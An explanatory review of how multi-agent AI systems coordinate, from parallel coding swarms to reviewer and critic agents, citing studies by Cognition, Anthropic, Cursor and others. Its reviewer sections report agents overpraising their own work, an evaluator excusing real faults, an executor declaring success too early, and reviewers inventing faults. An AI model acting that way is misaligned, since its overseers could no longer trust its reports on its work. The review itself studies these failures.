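Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to write better answers from the same search results, using these questions as the reward. The share of answers that got past the fourth question rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. An agent can improve how it reports conflicts without changing how it searches.

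### What a subagent's report should contain

A lead agent that receives only conclusions can't recognise a hidden profile, trace two reports to the same origin or tell two Michael Jordans apart. These experiments suggest that each important finding needs four parts:

| Part | Example | What the lead can do with it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claim | Born in 1963 | Compare it with other reports |
| Source | The profile, with a link, the relevant passage and where the profile got the date | Reopen it and check whether other reports share its origin |
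| Definition | The basketball player, not the professor | Tell ambiguity from contradiction |
| Confidence | High, because he joined the Bulls in 1984, which rules out 1998 | Decide whether to check further |

A subagent should give a reason for its confidence, because a bare "90%" may not mean much. Babu and colleagues use their agents' stated probabilities to find which ones disagree, but don't assume the probabilities are accurate. A subagent can also report whether its sources agree, whether they conflict, or whether it has only one. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) labels the evidence behind its reference answers this way.

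Reports also need to include the evidence against their conclusions. In one task by Imel and colleagues, a supplier has a perfect record on electrical safety but took nine days to respond to urgent repairs. A summary that mentions only the safety record is accurate but misleading.

The same researchers looked for a simple rule about which facts to keep when space is short. Keeping the rarest facts first gave 90% to 97% accuracy when the private facts supported the right answer, but only 18% to 40% when the supporting facts were shared and the misleading ones were private. On average, it did no better than choosing facts at random. Keeping the facts relevant to the decision did better on average, but misleading facts are often relevant too.

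Accuracy depended mainly on how far the remaining facts favoured the right or wrong option. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 13.5% of the time when its facts favoured the wrong option by two points, and 96.2% of the time when they favoured the right option by four or more. A subagent doesn't have the other agents' findings, so it can't work out that balance alone. It can send the strongest evidence on each side to the lead agent, which can then work out the overall balance.

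## Coding agents that write in parallel

When two research subagents disagree, the lead can compare their reports. Coding agents can disagree without either reporting it, because each builds its part in its own way. The lead may find out only when the parts don't fit together.

For this reason Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers in 2025 not to build multi-agent systems. It has since relaxed that advice and now says that several agents can contribute ideas, but only one should write.

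### A bird and a background that don't match

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, illustrates Cognition's original argument with a lead agent that must build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game where the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. The lead asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original. The lead then has to combine the two.

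Copying the user's request into both briefs wouldn't reliably fix this, because in practice the request usually comes from a longer conversation, and the lead may have read files and made choices before splitting the work. Yan therefore recommends giving each agent the full record of what the others have done.

Even that isn't enough if the subagents work at the same time. One might draw in chunky pixels and the other in smooth cartoon lines, because the user didn't specify a style and each agent had to pick one without seeing the other's choice. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

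The same thing can happen less visibly. Suppose one agent writes the part of a calendar program that stores appointments in universal time, while another writes the part that displays them and treats the stored times as local. Each part could pass its own tests, but the program would still show meetings at the wrong hour. Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, reports a conflict when two changes touch the same lines, but it wouldn't detect this mismatch between files.

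In 2025, Yan recommended using a single agent that does everything in order, so that each step takes account of earlier decisions. If the job is too long for the context window, a second model can compress the history into its key events and decisions, though Yan warns that this is hard to do well. Yan thought that agents couldn't yet talk out their differences, as human engineers do, much more reliably than one agent could work alone. Yan bases the argument on Cognition's experience with Devin and gives no measurements.

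### One agent writes and others advise

Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that groups of agents writing in parallel had still not caught on, but that some narrower designs worked. In these designs, one agent makes all the changes and the others add what Yan calls intelligence. The next section covers one of them, a loop in which a second agent reviews Devin's code.

Another approach is the "smart friend", in which a cheap, fast model does the work and can consult a stronger, more expensive one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this with its own SWE-1.5 model and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

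The weaker model may not recognize when it needs help, so Yan suggests making it consult the stronger model at least once per task, or always for certain jobs, such as resolving merge conflicts. The weaker model may also leave out important details when it asks for help, so Cognition sends the stronger model a copy of the weaker model's whole context. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" work better than narrow ones because they let the stronger model decide what is worth discussing.

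The advice can also go wrong when the weaker model hasn't opened an important file, because the stronger one tends to guess what the file contains. It works better if the stronger model tells the weaker one to read the file and ask again.

SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at judging when to ask for help or what to ask about. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better, but not as well as Cognition wanted. The design worked well when both models were strong. Cognition has paired Claude and GPT this way and reports real gains on the hardest problems, again without giving figures. With two strong models, deciding when to ask for help matters less than deciding which model is better at the task, such as debugging or writing tests.

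Having one writer also settles disagreements between the two models, because the writer can ignore the other's advice. In the cheap version that Cognition most wants to get working, the writer is the weaker model.

For larger jobs, a manager Devin splits the work among child Devins and combines the results. The job might be a feature that takes ten pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone must accept, or merge, before they take effect. Yan reports three faults that took dedicated work to fix, and that Cognition is still working on:

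- Managers give overly detailed instructions, which backfires when they don't know the code well.
- Agents assume that their children know what they know.
- A child that discovers something its siblings need doesn't pass it on unless it has instructions to.

Yan blames training for the first and last of these. Managers learned to delegate on small tasks, and models rarely trained on sending messages through a manager to the rest of a team.

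The children write code, so this design doesn't literally have one writer. It can work as Yan intends only if the manager gives each child a part that doesn't depend on a decision another child is still making. A UT Austin lecture on parallel subagents gives examples of splits that break this condition: two tasks that both decide the same data model, a task that needs output another agent hasn't designed yet, and several edits to one function that nobody owns. Yan's rule is therefore easier to defend if it means one writer per decision rather than per project.

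### Swarms that build a game

In an August 2026 study of groups of agents, Anthropic tested what happens without such a rule. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository.

Anthropic measured what share of the pull requests the agents merged, and how far they worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, "code sharing" is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score is an average that gives more weight to files of which it wrote more. If an agent wrote all of one file and half of another, its score is:

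(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

| Models | Merged most pull requests | Worked on shared files |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No | Yes, but often in conflict |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Yes | Hardly |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | Yes |

In swarms of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem by barely working together. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while also sharing files, though Anthropic notes that code sharing stayed low for all the models.

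Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview thus came close to Yan's rule, with one writer per file, although they were told to form teams and work together. This suggests the rule is a practical way to avoid collisions, but it doesn't show that the parts fit together. A high merge rate means the changes didn't conflict as text, and the mismatched bird and background would also have merged without trouble.

The games were bad whichever model built them. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. Bad coordination may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes, so we don't know whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to better software.

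Specifying teams or appointing a leader made little difference compared with simply telling the swarm's agents to form teams. Anthropic tried one prompt that specified which teams to form, such as programming, art direction and playtesting, and another that made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The chief executive may not have helped much because an agent that hands out tasks still doesn't see the small decisions inside each one. Anthropic publishes the merge and sharing figures only as averages over the three prompts, so they wouldn't show a modest effect of any one prompt.

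### Swarms that look for bugs

Coordination helped more clearly in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents that each searched an assigned section of the code. Both groups ran on Mythos Preview.

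| | Independent agents | Swarm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 100,000 |

The swarm found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but about half of them were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Dividing all the swarm's tokens by only the flaws inside those directories gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers that comparable with the independent agents' rate, though 21 flaws are too few to give a precise figure.

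So a good part of the swarm's advantage may have come from its agents' freedom to choose where to search. Anthropic doesn't report testing independent agents with the same freedom, which would show what the forum added. The forum probably added something, because the swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

The swarm and the independent agents together found 275 flaws, but only 12 of these were found by both. The independent agents found 21, including 9 that the swarm missed. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

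This result is consistent with Yan's rule because the agents were reading code rather than building on each other's work. If one agent misses a flaw, no other agent's work breaks.

### Why copies of one agent collide

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a named line of changes that programmers keep separate from the main code until they are ready. Agents that choose the same branch name in a shared repository can accidentally mix their work, or Git may reject their uploads.

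Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and in 153 of them (35%), both agents picked this name. If each agent had chosen at random from 100 names, only about 1% of pairs would have matched.

The agents tended to have the same first idea because they ran on the same model, had the same instructions and started from the same point. When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to create something impressive, more than half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

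Copies that make the same unstated choices are more likely to produce parts that match, which should help a little with Yan's problem. But sameness does harm when agents need to do different things, such as taking different tasks or using a shared resource at different times. In one run of another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. The agents had all arrived at the same strategy of repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second.

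Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but whether this works depends on the model and its instructions. Agents in ordinary use should also collide less, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

### A compiler built by 16 agents

Two large projects have had many agents write code at once, and the engineers who ran them have described what went wrong. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks in early 2026 and cost just under $20,000.

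Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, with no orchestrator and no way to message the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own and uploaded the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

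This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because that was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the search by handing some of those files back to GCC. The agents were now looking at different files, so they found different bugs. They later needed another method for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

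The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three types of processor. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and likened it to "a competent textbook implementation", according to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. Towards the end of the project, new features also frequently broke old ones.

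### A browser built by hundreds

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had hundreds of agents at a time build a web browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, the engineer behind the project, reports that they wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that Cursor tried on the way:

| Design | Outcome |
| :- | :- |
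| Equal agents that claim work in one shared file | 20 agents worked at the pace of one to three, and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor to carry out the plan, workers and a judge | Too rigid, and as slow as the slowest worker |
| One executor that also plans | Overloaded: it did work itself and declared success too early |
| Planners, subplanners and workers | Ran for a week without intervention |

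In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job but writes no code. It can assign parts of the job to subplanners, which do the same on a smaller scale. Workers take single tasks, each in its own copy of the code, and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report with any concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan. A planner can therefore learn of a conflict that the workers can't see.

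Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it and left the workers to resolve conflicts. Lin also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it and interfered with each other's work. Tolerating a small, steady number of errors was faster, though Lin thinks such a system needs a final clean-up before release.

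Having agents claim tasks with locks worked for Carlini but not for Cursor, probably because the locks were designed differently. Carlini's agents each locked one task, and Git enforced the locks. Cursor's agents all had to lock the same file, and often failed to release it. The two also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

Both projects show that many agents can write one large program. Yan replies that such demonstrations have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Carlini's compiler agents could work on the kernel in parallel only once they had GCC to check against, which supports Yan's point. An agent has no such test for whether its bird is in the right style. Cursor's final design is also much like Cognition's manager design. Cursor's first browser ended up with an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on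 the original instructions.

### Subagents and agent teams in Claude Code

In June 2025, Yan cited Claude Code as an example of restraint, because its subagents mostly answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. Claude Code now offers parallel subagents that can edit code, and experimental agent teams.

| | Subagents | Agent teams |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Communication | Report to the agent that started them; named ones can message each other | Message each other directly |
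| Who coordinates | The main agent | The teammates, usually with a shared task list |
| Best suited to | Focused tasks where only the result matters | Work that needs discussion |
| Token use | Lower | Higher |

The team's lead puts tasks on the list, and teammates claim them. A lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task, and teammates can't claim a task that depends on another until that other task is complete. The user can also message any teammate without going through the lead.

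These features prevent duplicate work better than they prevent incompatible decisions. A teammate can send the lead a plan before writing any code, but Anthropic says that Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Two teammates could therefore both get approval for incompatible plans.

Teammates that edit the same file overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each one different files. Subagents can instead work in separate worktrees, which are independent copies of the project's files, according to Anthropic's guide to running agents in parallel. Separate copies prevent overwriting, but someone has to merge them, and the calendar program would still handle time in two different ways after the merge.

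Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends keeping closely connected changes in one context window, much as Yan does. For teams, Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates and with jobs, such as research and review, that don't require writing code in parallel.

### The case for fewer agents

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and advised companies to remove many of their existing subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which each team builds its own subagent and a central team puts an orchestrator on top, so the system copies the company's organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer-facing agent. The subagents slowed the agent down, and it struggled to keep a consistent tone.

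Anthropic recommends replacing such specialists with a single agent. Each specialist's instructions become a "skill", a file that the agent opens only when a task needs it. Until then, the agent sees just a short description of the file. It finds tools in the same way. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this often worked better than either subagents or one very large prompt, and often cost less. One customer found it about twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

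Anthropic argues that an agent that has seen the result of every earlier step can connect them, while a lead agent with subagents sees only summaries. Yan originally made the same argument for using a single agent. The main objection was that one agent would need too much text in its context, and skills address this. Anthropic adds that models since Opus 4.5 can handle more by themselves.

The advice still allows subagents for much the same reasons as Anthropic's earlier guidance: parallel work, a clean context and specialisation. But developers should now split work to keep the context clean only if they have measured a single agent getting worse as its context fills up.

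The evidence is thin. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, points out that the advice also promotes Anthropic's migration tools. The article does cite separate support from the testing company Vals AI, which found that teams of agents barely improved results and cost considerably more.

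Folding in a subagent can also introduce faults. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-support agent became faster but began answering a delivery-date question itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist as before. Anthropic suggests collecting about ten sample tasks with known good answers, folding in one subagent at a time and running each task more than once. In one case, a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.

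In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (July 2026), Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, argues that subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the lead's context, and less because they save time. Failed attempts and repeated file searches can stay with the subagent. If they reach the lead, they compete for its attention at every later step, even if its context has plenty of room left.

The argument comes from one session in which Claude Code ran four subagents. Three of them took about 12 minutes to finish work that would have taken about 25 in sequence. But when Garg followed the lead's suggestion to check on the agents, the lead loaded a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and later did so again. The lead judged that this had used more tokens than the subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no token counts to confirm this and treats it as a hypothesis.

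Two subagents in the session also separately worked out how the same part of the program functioned, and another temporarily set aside uncommitted changes across the whole repository while others were still writing. Garg now prefers two to four agents at a time, bars them from repository-wide Git operations and treats overlapping files as a reason to merge tasks.

Garg and Anthropic agree that the same agent should handle tasks that need the same understanding of the code. They differ over how much of the work the lead should see, which probably depends on what later steps need. For example, a lead building the calendar program has to know that appointments are in universal time, but it doesn't need to see the twenty files that a subagent read to find that out.

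## Reviewer agents that check code

Cognition's one-writer rule still allows a second agent to check the writer's code. Cognition launched a reviewer in January 2026 after customers said reviewing code had become a bigger bottleneck than writing it, according to its *Devin Review* (2026). Cognition's *Fast and Comprehensive Code Review, Now in Windsurf* (2026) reports that by May the reviewer was checking hundreds of thousands of pull requests a day.

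Unlike the hidden conflicts between agents that write in parallel, a reviewer's objections are explicit, so the problem is deciding which ones to accept.

### The loop between Devin and Devin Review

Devin writes a change and opens a pull request. Devin Review, a separate agent, reads the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs in the code. It hasn't seen Devin's conversation with the user. Its findings go to the Devin session that wrote the code, which decides whether to fix each one, check it further or pass it to the user. If Devin makes a fix, Devin Review can check the new version, and the cycle repeats.

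The coder therefore decides first whether complaints about its own work are valid. According to Cognition's documentation, Devin posts a summary of what it fixed and the findings it leaves for the user. The findings it rejects appear only in a separate list, where the user can reopen them, so someone who reads only the pull request won't know that the agents disagreed.

Yan reports that Devin Review catches an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes. About 58% of those bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes.

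These figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. Finding two would be a poor result if a typical pull request had ten. Yan adds that further rounds often find new bugs, so either one round misses some or the fixes introduce them. The figures also don't cover false alarms, and Yan doesn't say who confirmed that the bugs were real. We don't know how many bugs Devin would have found by checking its own work again.

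### Why a fresh context may help

A model can find bugs in code that the same model has just written. Yan attributes this partly to the coder's context being cluttered after hours of work, while the reviewer starts with little more than the change. The reviewer also has to infer the code's purpose from the code itself, so it may question something that the coder accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure design.

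Experiments only partly support this. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a model's reviews of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. The reviews were given an F1 score out of 100, which falls when a reviewer misses planted errors or reports anything else.

| Type of review | Score |
| :- | :- |
| Fresh session that sees only the work | 28.6 |
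| Session that produced the work | 27.1 |
| Fresh session that also sees the original request | 23.8 |
| Second review in the session that produced the work | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over the other two could be due to chance. A fresh session may be no better than one careful review by the agent that did the work.

A reviewer's fresh context can also be large. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, says that reviews are much better when the model can read the whole repository instead of only the changed lines. The benefit of a fresh context probably comes from leaving out the coder's reasoning. The review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* even describes the change as the work of "another engineer", although Codex may have written it.

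### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A fresh context doesn't change what a model learned in training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coder and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to miss the same faults. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can check only whether the code makes sense, not whether it does the right thing. Yan replies that any shared bias comes from training, which "we can assume is quite high-quality", but gives no evidence for this.

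Suppose 20% of changes are faulty, the reviewer catches 60% of the faults, and the coder fixes every fault the reviewer catches:

20% × 40% = 8% of changes stay faulty

Now suppose the reviewer is blind to half of the faults and catches 60% of the rest. The blind half leaves 10% of changes faulty, and the other half leaves 4%:

10% + (10% × 40%) = 14% of changes stay faulty

More reviews by the same model make the difference larger. If each review catches 60% of the remaining faults that the model is able to see, the results are:

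| Reviews | Still faulty, no blind spot | Still faulty, blind to half |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 10.6% |

With the blind spot, repeated reviews by one model can't get below 10%. Adding a second reviewer with an unrelated blind spot of the same size would leave 9.8% after one review each, which is only slightly better than the 11.6% left by two reviews from one model.

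A catch rate measured on real faults already includes the blind spot. But if a company tests its reviewer on faults that the same model planted, the model may have planted only the kinds of fault it knows to look for. The company could then measure a catch rate of 60% and expect 8%, when the true figure is closer to 14%.

### Whether a different model finds more

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one review by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found only 64 (42.7%). If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, so the two models seem to miss some, but not all, of the same errors.

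The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On code, though, Claude reviewing its own work scored higher than any outside model (40.7, against 37.2 for GPT-5.4), while on documents GPT-5.4 was far ahead (42.1 to 24.5). The scoring is also rough, because a program matched findings to errors by line number and keyword, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The material was in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found.

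Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, instead measured whether the code worked after the review. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer read each solution, without running it, and returned a final version. Hidden tests then showed what share of the programs were correct:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
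| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 and broke 6, so review by the same model can be worthwhile. Claude did slightly better with GPT's drafts, fixing 26 and breaking 5. But when GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13.

The writer's skill seems to matter more here than whether the reviewer is a different model. Claude's drafts had few errors, so a reviewer had more chances to do harm than good. No combination beat Claude working alone, which cost $0.23 per problem, while a GPT draft with a Claude review cost $0.44.

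Some of GPT's improvement may not come from correcting bugs. In one of the "fixes" that Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading the solution. They don't say how often this happened.

The arithmetic above assumed that reviews never break anything. GPT broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, or about 12%. In the earlier example, where 80% of changes start out sound, a reviewer with that rate would add nearly 10 percentage points of new faults. The 8% would rise to about 18%, hardly better than the 20% without a review, and the 14% would rise to about 24%, which is worse than no review.

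### When the coder and the reviewer disagree

Suppose a user asks Devin to keep an old export function because one customer still depends on it. Devin Review finds two functions that do the same job and recommends deleting the old one. This would be sensible if no customer needed it, but Devin was told about the customer and can reject the recommendation.

Yan considers this filtering essential. A coder that accepts every finding may disobey the user, do work that nobody requested or get stuck in a loop, because each fix is new code and a reviewer can nearly always find something else to say about it. candost.blog's *AI code review fights between Claude Code and Devin* describes one developer's set-up, in which Claude Code writes code, Devin reviews it, and they repeat this until Claude Code has addressed every comment. The developer is happy with it, but this stopping rule lets the reviewer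 decide when the work is done.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models report errors in correct code, and that asking them for explanations and proposed fixes can make this worse. A model that has to propose a fix may invent a fault to fix.

Products limit review loops in fairly crude ways. Cognition caps the cost of automatic reviews on each pull request, which can end a loop without settling anything. Anthropic's guide to its reviewer, *Code Review*, suggests reporting only important problems after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone".

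The coder should make the final decision on most of the reviewer's findings, because it has the user's request and has to keep the whole change consistent. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer (GPT) made the final decision, so the coder (Claude) could not reject GPT's 13 harmful rewrites. We don't know how many of them Claude would have rejected.

The coder is judging its own work, so it shouldn't be able to dismiss a severe finding without evidence. If the two agents disagree about what the code does, either can write a test and run it. If the coder followed the user's instructions but the reviewer objects because the request was unsafe, such as storing passwords unencrypted, the user should decide.

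This only works if the user hears about the disagreement. Cognition is also testing an Autoapprover, which can approve selected pull requests without human review. If Devin wrongly rejects a finding on one of these, a person might never see it.

### An evaluator that excused faults

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications that gives the checking agent more power. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on what counts as finished. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator also grades the work on criteria such as functionality and design, and if any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator has to try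 again.

Anthropic used separate agents to do the work and evaluate it because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. But the evaluator was lenient too. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they didn't matter much and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

The engineer who built the system read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored.

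The full system produced a playable game, while a single agent produced one that didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost over 20 times as much. Each was run only once, and the full system also had a planner, so we can't credit the evaluator with the whole improvement.

When Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it had the evaluator check the work only at the end instead of at every stage. The evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the newer model handled well alone, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. This fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that review helped the weaker writer but not the stronger one.

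### Leaving the decision to people

Anthropic's Code Review product has less power than that evaluator because it never approves or blocks a change. Several agents read a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The system then ranks the remaining bugs and posts them as comments.

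Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) says that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system.

| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate may be higher, because an engineer who ignores a dubious comment may not bother to mark it.

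OpenAI uses a more demanding measure for its own reviewer, the share of comments after which authors change their code. That share is 52.7%, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). OpenAI accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since developers stop reading comments from a reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz warns that developers may also come to rely too much on the reviews, in which case human approval adds little.

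### Critics that can veto work

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing financial data made by their company, Isotopes AI. A planner writes the steps and the criteria for success, and the user approves them before work starts. Other agents then write and run the code. Critics, which run on models from a different company than the code writers' models, check the code, the charts and the final output. Any critic can veto the work and send it back, so the user sees only what all of them have approved. If the critics contradict each other or keep rejecting the work, the system refers the problem to a human.

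The results cover 522 sessions with real users:

| Outcome | Sessions |
| :- | :- |
| Passed the critics first time | 130 |
| Recovered after the code or chart critic objected | 344 |
| Recovered after the output critic objected | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues calculate that the code and chart critics caught 87.8% of the errors that reached them and the output critic caught 14.6% of the rest. Users rejected 7.9% of all sessions. Repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of the cost of the 392 sessions that needed them.

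The catch rates are probably too high. The calculation treats each of those 392 sessions as containing an error, so a critic rejecting sound work and later approving another version counts as a catch. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. They also count a session as a success if the user didn't reject it, but a user can easily accept a wrong total.

A smaller test, with a known answer, was to compare nine invoices with a company's recorded expenses and find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent got it right in 6 of 10 attempts, and the full system in 18 of 20. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. The results suggest that the full system helps, but they come from a few attempts at one task. The system also differs from the single agent in much more than having critics, so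 the test can't isolate the critics' effect.

### Tests and other checks that need no judgement

Many of the faults these critics catch can be found without a language model. In one Isotopes session, the code critic noticed that the program had failed to extract invoice numbers, dates and amounts. A check for empty columns would have caught the same faults every time, using almost no compute.

Compilers, style checkers and automated tests give the same verdict on the same code, and they have no way to dismiss a failure as minor. Anthropic therefore suggests telling its Code Review product to skip anything that automatic checks already enforce. Devin responds to these checks as well as to reviewers. It can fix a failed test or a style error without asking anyone, according to Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026).

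Tests can also catch faults in a reviewer's blind spot. In the earlier example, the reviewer with a blind spot left 14% of changes faulty. Tests that catch half of the remaining faults, whether or not the reviewer can see them, would reduce that to 7%. A second review by the same model would reduce it only to 11.6%.

Automatic checks can also direct a reviewer's attention. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) studied models that judge programs in COBOL, an old language that many businesses still use. The models often missed faults that depend on several distant lines, such as using a file before opening it. The researchers added hints about such faults to the models' instructions so that the models would recheck what they had missed.

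But a test checks only what its author thought of. A test for the calendar program that mixes up universal and local time could create a meeting at 3 p.m. and check that it still appears at 3 p.m. That test would fail on a computer in New York but pass on a server set to universal time, as many are.

A test can also repeat the coder's misunderstanding if the coder writes both the test and the code. Anthropic's evaluator and the Isotopes planner reduce this risk by having the criteria settled before anyone writes code. Isotopes also has the user approve them, so the user has a chance to correct a misunderstanding that all the agents share.

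## Why recorded multi-agent runs failed

The log of a run records the agents' messages and actions in order, so it shows how they produced the finished work that reviewers and tests check. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such logs from seven open-source systems and listed 14 ways runs go wrong. They call the list the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

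MAST describes what went wrong but can't show whether a single agent would have done better on the same task. Researchers at Google and MIT later tested that.

### From 150 logs to 14 types of failure

Two of the seven systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. The others include HyperAgent, which repairs code, and AG2, which worked on maths problems. The systems used models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all old by late 2026. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system, but these rates can't be used to rank the systems because their tasks differed.

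The researchers didn't start with a list of expected faults. Expert annotators read 150 logs, described the faults they saw, and grouped the descriptions until further logs stopped producing new types. Several annotators then labelled the same logs separately, discussed their differences and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

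kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

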